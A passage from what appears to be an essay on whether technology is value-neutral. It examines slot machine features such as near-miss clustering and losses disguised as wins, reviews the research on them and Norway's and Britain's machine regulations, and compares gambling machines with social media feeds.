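A virtual reel also lets the designer choose what players see when they lose. Suppose the jackpot symbol has one virtual stop out of 64, and the blank spaces directly above and below it have six each (the sixes are invented). In 64 spins, the symbol then lands on the payline once and just misses it 12 times, on average. Since the window shows three rows, the player sees the symbol on 13 of those spins, or about one in five. On an ordinary 22-stop reel, it would appear on three spins in 22, or about one in seven. The virtual reel therefore shows the jackpot symbol more often than the ordinary reel, but the symbol lands on the payline only about a third as often.

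Harrigan and Dixon call this technique clustering and found it in both games with traditional reels. The two video games had no virtual reels but produced near misses by spreading a symbol unevenly across the reels. In one, Lucky Larry's Lobstermania, a player enters a bonus round by getting a lobster on each of the first three reels, which carry two, five and six lobsters. The player often sees lobsters on the second and third reels but seldom on the first. The uneven spread has only a small effect. With four lobsters on each reel, the bonus round would come up slightly more often, and exactly two lobsters would appear on 2.0% of lines instead of 2.2%.

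Skinner suggested in 1953 that almost hitting the jackpot makes people more likely to keep playing, and that this "costs the owner of the device nothing". In *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* (2009), Clark, Lawrence and colleagues tested how near misses feel by giving 40 volunteers a game with two reels of six symbols. Either the volunteer or the computer chose a symbol on the left reel, and the volunteer won 50 pence if the right reel stopped on the same one. This happened on a sixth of the trials. On a third of them the right reel stopped one place away, a near miss, which is the same rate as on an ordinary six-stop reel.

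After each trial the volunteers rated how pleased they were and how much they wanted to continue. When they had chosen the symbol themselves, they found near misses less pleasant than clear misses but were keener to play on after them. Near misses did not make them keener when the computer had chosen. Clark and colleagues also scanned the brains of 15 other volunteers and found that near misses increased activity in the ventral striatum and the insula, two areas that also responded to wins.

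Choice mattered in this experiment, and slot machine designers add choices that have no effect on the odds. In Lobstermania's bonus round, players pick from a group of lobsters and then from nine buoys, and the screen then shows what the other buoys held. Harrigan and Dixon found from the design sheets that a random draw decides the prize.

*The near-miss effect in online slot-machine gambling* (Palmer, 2022) repeated the ratings experiment with people recruited online. Near misses again made them want to continue. In further experiments, near misses led people to spin sooner and to bet more on the next spin. However, Palmer's participants found near misses more pleasant than clear misses, the opposite of what Clark and colleagues found. If the frustration of just missing drove people on, we would expect them to dislike near misses. The effect on motivation therefore seems fairly reliable,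 but its explanation is uncertain.

People who want to continue may still stop, and the evidence that near misses prolong play is much weaker. In the best-known experiment, Kassinove and Schare showed three groups near misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins, then removed all wins and near misses. The 30% group went on to play about ten more spins on average, and the other groups six or seven. Pisklak and colleagues object that a few very persistent players could have produced this average. They add that a later series of three experiments found an effect of near-miss frequency only once, and then 66% worked best. In another much-cited experiment, a near miss came before every win, so it signalled a good chance of winning on the next spin, which it doesn't on a casino machine. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* (2026) still repeats the 30% figure as a finding.

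Pisklak and colleagues ran their own test with 296 students. Each spin cost 5 cents, and one spin in five paid 40 cents. After 300 spins the wins stopped without warning, and the experimenters replaced them with near misses for some students and "far misses" for others. Among the 178 students who got this far, near misses made no significant difference to how long they kept playing. Similar experiments with pigeons found no clear effect either.

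This failure doesn't show that near misses have no effect. The far misses also showed two winning symbols out of three, only in the last two positions instead of the first two, so the groups saw fairly similar outcomes. The game had also paid out an average of 8 cents for every 5 cents staked, which no casino machine does. In a further experiment, pigeons did not persist longer even for a signal that had reliably predicted food, which suggests that this kind of test may miss real effects. But other measures of behaviour have not supported the claim either. Pisklak and colleagues cite a study of 36 people at electronic roulette terminals in a casino, which found no sign that near misses made them play longer or place more bets. FORRT's *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour*, an entry in a database of replications, records that near misses on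 scratch cards raised the urge to gamble but not the number of cards people bought.

### Losses that sound like wins

On a traditional machine, a player bets on one line across the reels. On a video machine, she can bet on many lines at once, most of them zigzags, and each line is in effect a separate game. Suppose she bets 5 cents on each of 20 lines, $1 in all, and one line pays 30 cents. She has lost 70 cents, but the machine outlines the matching symbols, counts up the 30 cents and plays the sounds that go with a win.

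These losses disguised as wins become more common as players bet on more lines. In *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines*, Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues (2010) analysed all 259,440,000 possible results in Lobstermania, which has up to 15 lines:

| Lines played | Spins that return at least the stake | Losses disguised as wins | Spins that return nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
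| 1 | 5.1% | 0% | 94.9% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 6.0% | 82.1% |
| 10 | 13.3% | 13.8% | 72.9% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 18.4% | 67.4% |

Someone who plays one line hears the winning sounds on about one spin in twenty, while someone who plays all 15 lines hears them on about one in three, though more than half of the spins with those sounds lose money. Spreading a bet over more lines breaks one large gamble into many small ones, so the player's credit falls more smoothly, but the average loss per dollar stays the same if every line has the same odds.

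To find out how people react, Dixon and colleagues had 46 students who had not played slot machines in a casino in the past year play a real Lobstermania machine. The students played all 15 lines at $3.75 a spin in two 15-minute sessions, using the experimenters' money. Electrodes on their fingers measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating and is a common sign of arousal. Among the 40 students with usable readings, disguised losses produced a larger response than ordinary losses, and the experimenters could not distinguish it from the response to real wins. However, the students' heart rates slowed markedly only after real wins.

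In a 2013 article for *Risk&Regulation*, Schüll writes that gamblers' brains do not distinguish these false wins from actual ones. Her claim goes further than this experiment, which measured sweat and heartbeats and did find a difference in the heartbeats. A gambler can also be excited by a flashing screen and still know that they have lost.

Players' own estimates of how often they won are better evidence that they are mistaken. Stop Predatory Gambling's *Why You Keep Losing at Slot Machines* (2013) describes an experiment in which players won 28 times on average. They estimated 33 wins after playing without sound and 36 after playing with it. Sound increased the overestimate, but most of it was present without sound. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, a systematic review by Barton, Yazdani and colleagues (2017), found the same kind of overestimate in five studies.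 Most of this research comes from Canada, so more studies from elsewhere would be useful.

Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, tested the same players with different sounds. People usually pause a little longer before the next spin after a win than after a loss. When a negative sound followed disguised losses as well as ordinary ones, players' pauses after disguised losses became more like their pauses after ordinary losses. A small design change therefore altered how the same people responded to the same results, though a shorter pause is not in itself a harm.

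### Speed, price and time on device

A player's expected loss per hour is the bet multiplied by the number of spins per hour and by the house edge, the share of each bet that the casino keeps on average. At 600 one-dollar spins an hour and a house edge of 10%, the player loses an average of $1 × 600 × 0.10 = $60 an hour.

By Harrigan and Dixon's estimate, the traditional games in Ontario allowed about 600 spins an hour and the video games about 1,200. Pressing the button again while the reels were turning made the video games faster still. The house edge could vary between machines that looked identical. One approved version of Lobstermania kept 3.8% of the money staked and another kept 15%. The table gives the expected hourly loss at $1 a spin, with 300 spins as the pace of an old machine with a handle:

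| Spins an hour | House edge 3.8% | House edge 10% | House edge 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $11.40 | $30 | $45 |
| 600 | $22.80 | $60 | $90 |
| 1,200 | $45.60 | $120 | $180 |

The casino also earns more if the player stays longer, and the industry calls this length of stay "time on device". Schüll shows that designers pursued it deliberately. An industry analyst, Leslie Cummings, wrote about removing "dead time" from play. Buttons replaced handles so that players could rest a hand in one place. Banknote slots, and credits in place of coins, removed the need to stop and feed the machine. One firm tilted its screens at 38 degrees to prevent slouching, which tires players more quickly, and another shaped its seats to keep players' legs from going numb. Some machines printed bingo tickets so that players waiting for the next bingo game had no reason to get up.

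Speed and duration can conflict, because a player who loses money faster may run out sooner. Small, frequent payouts ease this conflict. Nathan Leland of Silicon Gaming said, "Positive reinforcement hides loss." A designer at Anchor Gaming told Schüll that players feel they are "winning all the time" while they put in 25 and get back 15, over and over.

From these interviews and trade articles, we can answer one of the questions that the philosophical debate left for evidence, whether a feature is there because of the effect in question. Designers included several of these features to produce long sessions, so those sessions are not an accidental effect of a neutral amusement.

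The size of the features' effect is less certain. In *Could the provision of multiple game themes be a neglected gambling product structural characteristic?*, Newall, Hayes and colleagues (2025) cite a study of more than 40,000 online gamblers in which eight design features explained only 7.7% of the variation in how many bets people made. But a feature that all the games share cannot explain why some people play more than others, even if everyone would play much less without it. If every game in a casino were fast, for example, speed would explain none of the variation between its customers. So the figure doesn't show that the rest of the variation depends on the person, as a defender of neutrality could argue, and we can't use it to predict what would happen if someone slowed all the machines down.

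Newall and colleagues also tested whether a choice of visual themes makes people play longer, which seemed likely. They gave 990 people £5 to keep or gamble on a simulated machine, and let some of them switch between four themes. Having the choice did not make people play longer. For ethical reasons, the experiment excluded people at the highest risk of gambling problems, who might have responded differently. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a feature works just because casinos use it.

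### Applying Miller's conditions

On Miller's account, a feature embodies a value if it serves a value-laden function and has no other reasonable justification. One such function would be to mislead players about how likely they are to win or how much they are losing. The features of a slot machine differ widely in how well they meet this test.

The random number generator serves an obvious innocent purpose by stopping players and casinos from predicting results. Fast buttons are convenient, and some players ask for them. Betting on many lines gives players a choice and makes their results less erratic. None of these features meets the conditions, even though designers have used speed and multiple lines to get people to stake more.

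Virtual reels are harder to classify. Their inventor, Telnaes, wrote that the machine should look more generous than it was, which is a clear statement of purpose. But virtual reels also make bigger jackpots possible, which many players like. If that is a reasonable justification, virtual reels fail the test despite Telnaes's stated purpose.

However, although bigger jackpots require longer odds, they don't justify hiding those odds or making them look shorter. A casino could print the odds on the machine. Video slot machines can also have long odds without virtual stops. Lobstermania has five reels with between 46 and 50 stops each, and its top combination on a single line comes up about once in 8.1 million spins. In 1984, when designers had only a few physical reels to work with, Telnaes could have replied that making the odds longer also meant making them look shorter, but that reply is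 weaker now.

Clustering can't be justified even in this way. To make the jackpot rare, the designer has to give most of the virtual stops to other positions on the reel, but the odds would be the same if the blank spaces that got them were far from the jackpot symbol. The only evident reason to choose the spaces beside it is to show more near misses. A reader can discover this from the design sheet, as Harrigan and Dixon did, without interviewing the designer. This is a fairly good answer to Pitt's challenge to point to the value on a drawing. The arrangement of the numbers on the sheet has a purpose beyond making the jackpot rare, though Pitt could object that they are only numbers.

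The celebration of disguised losses is also hard to justify. A player who gets back 30 cents of a $1 bet needs to know that, but a silent counter could show her both the 30 cents returned and the 70 cents lost.

A manufacturer might answer that the near misses and the music are there for fun, and that fun is justification enough. There is some evidence for this. Barton and colleagues describe a study in which people who saw disguised losses but no near misses enjoyed the game more than people who saw no disguised losses. But if people enjoy a disguised loss because they take it for a win, the fun depends on the deception and cannot justify it. The justification is better if they know they have lost and like the music anyway, just as people watching a horror film know that it is only a film. Players' inflated estimates of winning suggest that many of them do not know they have lost.

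So clustering and the celebration of losses are the strongest candidates for embodied values in the machine, and the value they embody is a bad one. This does not depend on whether near misses prolong play, because a signal can have the function of misleading people even if it earns the casino nothing. A defender of the neutrality thesis can still attribute the deceit to the designer, as with the narrow turnstile, but cannot claim that the machine is a general-purpose tool that some people misuse. Someone who plays Double Diamond Deluxe exactly as its makers intended will see the misleading near misses.

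### Players who want the zone

Schüll reports in *Risk&Regulation* that most of the gamblers she interviewed played to reach a trancelike state, which some of them call "the zone", rather than to win big. In the zone, they lose track of time, money and their surroundings. One woman in *Digital Gambling* would rather spend two hours gambling away a jackpot than stop to collect it. Another resented anyone who spoke to her, even to congratulate her.

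This gives the industry a strong argument that designers may merely be following demand and supplying what their most devoted customers want. Silicon Gaming sped up its video poker because experienced players found it slow, and shortened its bonus animations when it learned that these players found them an interruption. Schüll's own subtitle refers to a coincidence of desire and design.

But the reply doesn't show that the machine is neutral. If the machine is good because it gives people the absorption they want, then its purpose is to produce absorption, and a tool made to provide something valuable is a poor example of a tool that carries no values. Van de Poel and Kroes could say that it embodies the value of escape, as the sea dike embodies the value of safety.

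Whether the reply defends the machine also depends on what the players want. One of them, Shelly, went in at about eight in the evening, intending to leave around midnight because she had work the next day, but she lost track of time until the sun was coming up. She wanted to get some sleep as well as to be in the zone, and the machine served only her wish for the zone.

A player who wants time in the zone also has a reason to care what it costs. Starting with $10 and betting $1 a spin, a player gets an average of 263 spins on the version of Lobstermania that keeps 3.8% of the money bet, but only 67 on the version that keeps 15%. Harrigan and Dixon point out that the two versions look the same and that players aren't told which one they are playing. If casinos were simply selling time, we would expect them to advertise the machines where it was cheaper.

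The complaint about deception also still applies even if some players seek the zone rather than a win. Near misses and disguised losses mislead people about winning, so they matter most to players who care about winning. Schüll's interviews focused on heavy gamblers, many of them addicts, and provide less evidence about someone who plays for an hour on holiday and thinks she nearly won.

The American Gaming Association, the industry's lobby group, says that addiction resides in people and not in machines. People do differ in how vulnerable they are. The psychiatrist Robert Breen found that regular players of video slots became addicted in about one year, compared with three and a half for traditional gambling. Some of that difference may be due to who plays, since Barton and colleagues report that electronic gambling machines seem to attract more people with depression than other forms of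 gambling do. But this does not rule out the machine's design as a cause. In *Risk&Regulation*, Schüll cites studies in which problem gamblers provided between 30% and 60% of slot machine revenue, and a firm that knows this has an incentive to design for them. The same passage describes industry conferences where speakers discussed how to turn casual gamblers into regular ones.

### The same techniques for good ends

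Gabe Zichermann replied on *60 Minutes* that the techniques that make products habit-forming also get people to exercise. This is true of many of the slot machine's techniques. A running app could give badges at unpredictable times, play cheerful sounds and make it easy to start another lap. Someone who has the time and can run longer without hurting their knees may benefit from doing so, so even "time on device" could be a sensible goal for a treadmill maker.

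This shows that a technique, like a material, can serve various ends. Steel can become a scalpel or a thumbscrew, but that does not make the thumbscrew versatile. The neutrality thesis is about artefacts, and a slot machine is an artefact that combines these techniques to get people to keep betting. Its owner could give the profits to a hospital, and American states do rely on gambling revenue to balance their budgets. But these are uses of the money, and the machine does the same thing to the player however the money is spent.

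Some of the techniques also work differently when they move from gambling to exercise. A basketball player who narrowly misses the hoop learns something about her throw, and she will probably get better if near misses encourage her to continue. Near misses on a slot machine carry no information, but Clark and colleagues suggest that the machines may exploit a way of learning that evolved for tasks of skill, where coming close is a sign of improvement.

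Disguised losses have no real counterpart in exercise. Suppose a step counter plays a fanfare when its owner has walked 3,000 of the 10,000 steps she was aiming for. The fanfare may overstate her progress, but she is probably a little healthier than if she had stayed on the sofa. A gambler who gets back 30 cents on a one-dollar bet would have been better off not playing. An equivalent step counter would play its fanfare for an activity that left her less fit, and nobody who wanted to help her exercise would have a reason to build one.

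## Changing the machines: Norway's ban and Britain's limits on stakes and speed

The American Gaming Association's view that addiction resides in people, not machines, has the same form as the gun lobby's slogan. In *Risk&Regulation*, Schüll groups gambling machines with guns, cigarettes and junk food, and asks whether the product and its design might be "partly to blame". Social Media Collective's *Can objects be evil?* quotes her book *Addiction by Design* as saying that some individuals are more vulnerable to addiction than others, and that some objects are more likely than others to trigger it.

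The comparison with guns is imperfect because a gambler chooses to use the machine, whereas a shooting victim seldom has a say in how the gun is used. That difference may affect who is to blame, but the industry's reply is also a claim about causes. If the problem lies only in the player, changing the machine should make little difference, because the same people will keep playing or find another game. Norway and Britain have both changed their machines.

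### Norway bans banknotes

In 2001 Norway had about 19,000 slot machines in grocery shops, shopping centres and bus stations (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021, *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation*). Hans Olav Fekjaer wrote, while the machines were still in use, that a player could lose more than $60 a minute. The government decided to give state-owned Norsk Tipping a monopoly on gambling machines, and the private operators sued. While the case was in the courts, the government banned the machines from taking banknotes, effective 1 July 2006.

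The machines stayed in place with the same games, but players now needed coins. According to SINTEF's *Changes in Norwegian gambling habits* (2010), change machines were also not allowed on the same premises. The rule therefore brought back one of the interruptions that designers had worked to remove. The total staked on slot machines fell from 27.8 billion kroner in 2005 to 23.2 billion in 2006, although the rule applied for only half of 2006.

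Hansen and Rossow's *Limited Cash Flow on Slot Machines* (2010) used school surveys of about 20,000 students aged 13 to 19 in each of three years, two before the ban and one after it. It found that teenagers gambled less often and had fewer gambling problems after the ban. According to *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling*, a review of such measures, the share who gambled at least 80 times a year fell about three times as much as the share who gambled at least 20 times. The ban therefore affected frequent gamblers as well as casual ones, which we might not expect if heavy gamblers were determined to play whatever the machine was like.

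The results for adults were weaker. *Gambling and gambling regulation in Norway* (Rossow, 2014) reports that calls to the national gambling helpline fell after the banknote ban, but surveys showed no change in problem gambling among adults. Engebø and colleagues think the intense public debate about slot machines at the time may also have discouraged some people from playing. Even so, the banknote ban comes closer than Norway's later measures to isolating the effect of design, since the machines were just as easy to find and only the way of paying had changed.

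### Norway removes the machines

The state won its case, and the machines disappeared on 1 July 2007. Because the ban removed the machines entirely, it cannot show the effect of any particular design feature. It does test whether people with a gambling problem simply switch to other forms of gambling, because lotteries, horse racing, sports betting, bingo and foreign websites were all still available.

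Most of the money people had been losing on slot machines did not move to other games. Engebø and colleagues report that gambling companies' revenue, which is what gamblers lose, fell from 11.7 billion kroner in 2005 to 7.9 billion in 2008. Slot machines made up 45% of the 2005 total, or about 5.3 billion. Losses on everything else therefore rose by about 1.5 billion. Even if former slot players accounted for the whole increase, it was less than 30% of what people had been losing on the machines.

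Engebø, who works for the Norwegian gambling regulator, and colleagues also analysed telephone surveys of about 28,000 people. The table shows the average share of respondents who had taken part in each activity in the past year. From 2009, the first row covers the machines that replaced the old ones.

| Activity | 2005–2007 | 2008–2013 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines or their replacements | 18.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
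| Games in bingo halls | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Foreign gambling websites | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Online casino, bingo and scratch games | 0.7% | 1.6% | 5.6% |

Some people, especially women, seem to have moved to bingo halls, which still had similar games. But the early increases were tiny compared with the fall in slot machine play. The growth of online games after 2014 is harder to interpret, because they were becoming popular in many countries and Norsk Tipping launched its own that year.

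Calls to the helpline fell from 2,100 in 2005 to 657 in 2008, but Rossow warns that interest in the helpline, which had opened only in 2003, may have been fading anyway. Lund's *Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers* (2009) provides better evidence because it surveyed the same 1,293 slot machine players before and after the ban. They gambled less and had fewer problems afterwards, and Lund found no sign that they had switched to other games. But the study had no comparison group, and people chosen because they gamble will often gamble less later, even without a ban.

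SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, found more mixed results when it interviewed 29 people who had answered newspaper advertisements about gambling problems. Of the 22 who had played slot machines, five had stopped before the ban, nine stopped or cut down a great deal because of it, and eight gambled as much as before or more. Some of those who stopped said they could now go out in public without being drawn to the machines. The eight who carried on are the best evidence here for the industry's reply. But they had moved to online slot machines, bingo machines, online poker or bingo, while those who cut down mainly played Lotto, which suggests that even the most persistent gamblers cared what kind of game they played.

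National surveys of problem gambling are less conclusive than any of this. SINTEF found a rate of 0.7% shortly before the ban and 0.8% a year after it, but the rate would have had to roughly halve or double for the surveys to detect a change. Engebø and colleagues give a longer series based on a different questionnaire, to which we can add the 2022 result from Pallesen, Mentzoni and colleagues (2023), in *Omfang av penge- og dataspillproblemer i Norge 2022*:

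| Year | At moderate risk or with a gambling problem | Slot machines at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 5.5% | Old machines, taking banknotes |
| 2007 | 4.3% | Old machines until 1 July |
| 2008 | 3.6% | Almost none |
| 2010 | 4.4% | New machines arriving |
| 2013 | 3.0% | New machines |
| 2015 | 3.2% | New machines and a state online casino |
| 2019 | 4.5% | The same |
| 2022 | 2.9% | The same |

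The fall up to 2008 is what we would expect if the machines had been causing harm. But the rate varied about as much between 2015 and 2022, without a comparable reform. The surveys also used different methods, and only 26% of those invited to the 2022 survey took part.

*Responsible product design* reports that gambling revenue rose after South Australia reduced the number of machines in its venues. Most gamblers noticed the reduction, but only a minority said they gambled less. South Dakota switched off all its machines for about three months. According to *Using the Synthetic Control Method*, a study of gambling bans and crime, requests for help and treatment fell quickly, then rose again when the machines came back, though not to their old level. The rise makes it less likely that the fall was a coincidence. It seems that removing some machines may achieve little if people can easily reach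 the rest.

### The replacement machines

In late 2008, Norsk Tipping began to install new machines, called Multix, about a fifth as many as before. *The Relationship Between Structural Game Characteristics and Gambling Behavior* (Leino, Torsheim and colleagues, 2014) describes how they worked. Players needed a personal card linked to their national identity number, so the system could add up their losses across every terminal in the country. In 2010, it locked players out after they lost 400 kroner in a day or 2,200 in a month. It also imposed a ten-minute break after an hour of continuous play. Rossow told the Nordic Welfare Centre that the machines also had toned-down lights and sounds.

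Rossow reports that helpline calls and gambling problems rose somewhat after the new machines arrived, but not to their earlier levels. We can't tell how much of the difference is due to design, because the new machines were gentler but also scarcer, and players could no longer use cash or play anonymously.

Leino and colleagues avoided this difficulty by comparing the eight games on the Multix terminals, which all had the same card, loss limits and locations. They used records of all the roughly 31,000 people who played the games in January 2010. People placed more bets on games that paid out more often and returned a larger share of the stakes. Reward features such as these explained 27% of the variation in the number of bets, whereas eight design features explained 7.7% in the study of online gamblers that Newall and colleagues cite. But eight games are too few to separate the effects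 of several features, and players chose which games to play.

### The slot machine on the phone

Norway's experience since then has been less encouraging. Norsk Tipping opened an online casino, KongKasino, in 2014 to draw people away from foreign websites. It consists mainly of slot games, according to *Concentration of gambling spending by product type*, and the company's overall loss limit is 20,000 kroner a month, about nine times the Multix limit of 2010. The regulator, Lotteritilsynet, reports in *Ansvarlegheit og kanalisering hos Norsk Tipping og Norsk Rikstoto* (2026) that KongKasino had 400,000 players in 2025, twice as many as about six years earlier.

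Lotteritilsynet's *Samtalestatistikk 2025* (2026), which has the helpline's newest figures, reports that first-time conversations about gambling rose by 44% in 2025, to 630. Online casino games came up in 590 of the year's 845 conversations about gambling, Multix in 12 and the old slot machines in none. The displacement that the industry's reply predicts, even if delayed, can't fully explain these figures, because 42% of the gamblers in first-time conversations were under 25. They were small children when the old machines disappeared, so online casinos have attracted new players with games much like those on the old machines.

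Callers also complained much more about foreign casinos than about Norsk Tipping's. In 2025, online casino games were the main or only problem in 422 first-time conversations. The player had used only foreign sites in 273 of these and only Norsk Tipping in 15, although the company estimates that it has 65% of the online casino market. Its loss limits may well be protecting people. But people who already have a problem may also go to foreign sites because they can keep losing there, so the figures don't show how much the limits help.

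Norsk Tipping made a much smaller change in November 2025. After the regulator criticised its tools for taking a break or self-excluding as inadequate, the company made them easier to see. The number of people excluding themselves from KongKasino then rose by 350%, and few reversed the decision. The players' characters alone can't easily explain this increase, because the games and odds were the same and players had been able to exclude themselves before. Some may have gone on to gamble on foreign sites, but many evidently wanted to stop and did so only when the button was easier to find.

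### Britain cuts the maximum stake

Fixed-odds betting terminals are machines in British betting shops that offer games such as roulette. According to London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Betting machine stakes cut to £2*, a player could stake up to £100 every 20 seconds, while the limit on the next most popular machines was £2. Since 2015, players had needed an account or permission from staff to stake more than £50 (Forrest and McHale, 2017, *FOB-Ts in British betting shops*). On 1 April 2019 the government cut the maximum to £2. The terminals stayed in the shops, but the most a player could stake in a minute fell from £300 to £6.

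In the year before the cut, gamblers lost over £1.1 billion on the terminals. The Christian Institute's *Money lost to addictive FOBTs drops dramatically* reports the regulator's figure of £624 million for the year to September 2019. Half of that year came before the cut, so the full effect was probably larger. The University of Birmingham's *Harmful impacts of gambling* reports that revenue fell by 45% and that harm fell as a result.

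Lower losses are a benefit in themselves, but they do not show that anyone gambled less compulsively. Someone who used to bet £20 a spin and now bets £2 will lose less even if she plays for just as many hours. Treatment records are more relevant. According to a LabourList post (2020) sponsored by campaigners for the cut, the share of clients who mentioned betting-shop machines fell from 26.4% in 2018–19 to 20.3% in 2019–20. This is encouraging, but the share could also have fallen because more people sought help for something else.

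The number of betting shops also fell that year, from 8,320 to 7,681, so the terminals became slightly harder to reach. Zarb-Cousin (2020), who directs the campaign group Clean Up Gambling, attributes the closures to bookmakers moving their customers online, where profits are higher. According to the LabourList post, online revenue merely continued its earlier growth. Both may be right if bookmakers had been moving customers online for years. The pandemic does not complicate these figures much, because the first lockdown covered only the last 11 days of the year to March 2020.

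### Britain changes online slots

In October 2021 Britain's Gambling Commission began requiring each spin of an online slot to last at least 2.5 seconds. It banned sounds and images that celebrate a return no bigger than the stake, and autoplay, which places one bet after another without the player pressing anything. Games also had to show players how much they had won or lost and how long they had been playing.

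These rules come closer to isolating the effect of design than Norway's ban does, because people could still play on the same phone at any hour, with no new limit on stakes. But several features changed at once, so a fall in gambling would not show which of them mattered. Betting shops had also reopened that year after pandemic closures, which could have drawn some people away from online games.

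The speed limit is fairly mild, since it allows 1,440 spins an hour, more than the 1,200 that Harrigan and Dixon estimated for Ontario's video machines. The rule on celebrations is stricter, and it is relevant to whether disguised losses have any reasonable justification. Companies could obey it without changing any game's odds or prizes, so the celebrations were never necessary to run the games.

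In April 2025 Britain also capped online slot stakes at £5 a spin, and in May it set a lower cap of £2 for people aged 18 to 24. Researchers could use this difference to study the effect of stake size, because people aged 24 and 25 are much alike, but 24-year-olds can stake less than half as much on the same game. If gambling differs more between the two ages than it did before the caps, the stake limit is a likely reason. The comparison would not show the effects of the lights, the sounds or the speed of play.

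### Vulnerable people and harmful machines

There is also good evidence that the person matters, since most people play these machines without serious trouble. Engebø and colleagues estimate that 20% to 25% of Norwegians played slot machines in 2005, when 5.5% were at moderate risk or had a problem with any form of gambling. So at least seven in ten slot machine players were in neither group. Pallesen and colleagues found a higher risk among men, people with little education or a low income, and people born outside Norway. *Prevalence of Adolescent Problem Gambling* describes a survey of Norwegian students that linked gambling problems to depression, alcohol abuse and dissociation (feeling detached from oneself or one's surroundings).

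Gambling may be the cause rather than the effect in some of these links, since losing a lot of money can make people depressed. But gambling losses can't change people's genes, and twin studies attribute roughly half of the variation in gambling problems to genetic differences. Some people with Parkinson's disease also begin to gamble compulsively after doctors prescribe drugs that imitate dopamine, and many stop when they come off the drug. Unlike Norway's banknote ban, these drugs change people's gambling without any change to the machines.

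Neither kind of evidence weakens the other. Suppose 1,000 people play a slot machine and 100 of them are especially vulnerable. The table gives invented numbers for how many would develop a gambling problem on a harsh machine and on a milder one.

| Players | Problems with the harsh machine | Problems with the milder machine |
|---|---|---|
| 100 vulnerable players | 30 | 10 |
| 900 other players | 18 | 9 |
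| Total | 48 | 19 |

On either machine, vulnerable people are a tenth of the players but more than half of those with problems. A researcher who studied only the harsh machine would rightly conclude that vulnerability is a powerful cause. Replacing that machine with the milder one would also prevent 29 of the 48 cases, 20 of them among vulnerable players, without changing anyone's genes.

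## The endless feed and the argument that people choose it

Others besides Harris have compared the phone to a slot machine. The New Inquiry's *Reparative compulsions* describes an essay in which the journalist Alexis Madrigal used Schüll's research to compare the time people lose on gambling machines with the time they lose on social media. The evidence about slot machines applies to phones only as far as the two are alike, so the comparison is worth checking feature by feature.

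### Five features that keep people on their phones

In many apps, a user can drag the feed down and let go to load whatever is new. Designers call this pull to refresh, and it is the feature that best fits Harris's comparison with a slot machine's lever. Voinea, Marin and Vică (2024) write in *Digital Slot Machines* that almost all social media platforms have this feature and endless scrolling because both can increase the time people spend online. The unpredictable reward may be a post that surprises or moves the user, or a sign of approval, such as a like.

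Infinite scroll removes the bottom of the page, much as credits in place of coins removed a pause from slot machine play.

Autoplay goes further, because the next video starts without any action from the user. On Netflix, a button for the next episode appears as the credits approach, and the episode begins after five seconds if the viewer does nothing. Autoplay is on by default, and subscribers can turn it off only in a web browser, although many watch on television. The closest gambling equivalent is the autoplay that Britain banned from online slots in 2021.

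Notifications reach people who are not using the app, which a machine in a casino cannot do. They also arrive unpredictably and only some are welcome, which is why Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) compare them to a slot machine in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*.

Snapchat's streaks are the least like a slot machine. The count goes up by one a day, so the reward is predictable. People keep going because they do not want to lose a number they have built up over months, whereas a slot machine player who walks away gives up nothing she has earned. A streak also takes two people, so anyone who stops ends it for a friend too.

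### Where the comparison fails

The most obvious difference between a feed and a slot machine is that nobody stakes money on a feed. A casino profits from its players' losses, but a social media company earns its money from advertisers, so an hour on the app can be both worthwhile for the user and profitable for the company. The user does give up time, but she may have spent it on something she values, so it is not lost in the way a stake is.

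She may also get real social benefits, such as news of her friends. Much of the unpredictability comes from other people. A slot machine's manufacturer sets the odds of a jackpot, but nobody at Instagram decides whether a user's cousin will get engaged this week. People never knew what they would find in their letterboxes either, and few would call a letterbox a gambling machine. The company adds to the unpredictability by choosing which posts come first and when to send an alert.

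The feed is more powerful than the slot machine in that its ranking depends on what each user did before, while a random number generator works the same way for every player. Voinea and colleagues add that a slot machine affects its players one at a time, while social media connects its users, so feelings such as anger can spread among them.

### Hostile scaffolds

Voinea and colleagues nevertheless class both slot machines and social media platforms as "hostile attentional scaffolds". An attentional scaffold is a designed object or process that systematically influences what people pay attention to. An alarm that reminds someone of a colleague's birthday is beneficial, because it directs her attention to something she has chosen. A scaffold is hostile if it works against the interests of the person using it and serves someone else's, usually its maker's. The idea comes from the philosophers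 Timms and Spurrett, who use the slot machine as a standard example. Another example is a supermarket that arranges its shelves to draw shoppers away from their lists and towards impulse purchases.

On this account, it matters less that feeds involve no stake, because the harm is that people's attention goes to things they did not choose and would not endorse. But Voinea and colleagues use the intention behind a scaffold's design to distinguish a hostile scaffold from one that is harmful by accident, such as a faulty satnav. They also say that ranking algorithms are not made to get people hooked, and merely look for patterns that raise engagement. If so, it isn't clear that the algorithms are hostile and not just harmful. Heyndels's idea of a selected function would help, because it does not require anyone to have meant to harm users.

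Voinea and colleagues also concede that whether a scaffold is beneficial depends heavily on how people use it, which is close to what defenders of neutrality say about hammers. They cite surveys in which 36% of American teenagers, and 32% of adults in a separate survey, said they spent too much time on social media. Since most people in both surveys did not say this, a defender could reply that the platform is a tool that most people handle well.

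### The reply that people like it

A simpler explanation for long sessions is that people enjoy what they see. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, from stated preferences, which people report. Someone may say that she ought to spend less time on her phone, but saying so takes no effort, whereas an hour on TikTok is an hour she could have spent on something else. She can delete the app in a few seconds. If she keeps it and uses it every day, she seems to like it, and a company that increases engagement is giving her more of what she likes.

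Like the argument that gamblers want to be in the zone, this reply is a better defence of the companies than of neutrality. If it is right, it answers the charge that feeds work against their users. But it depends on the assumption that people's behaviour shows what they want.

### Chips, salad and a divided self

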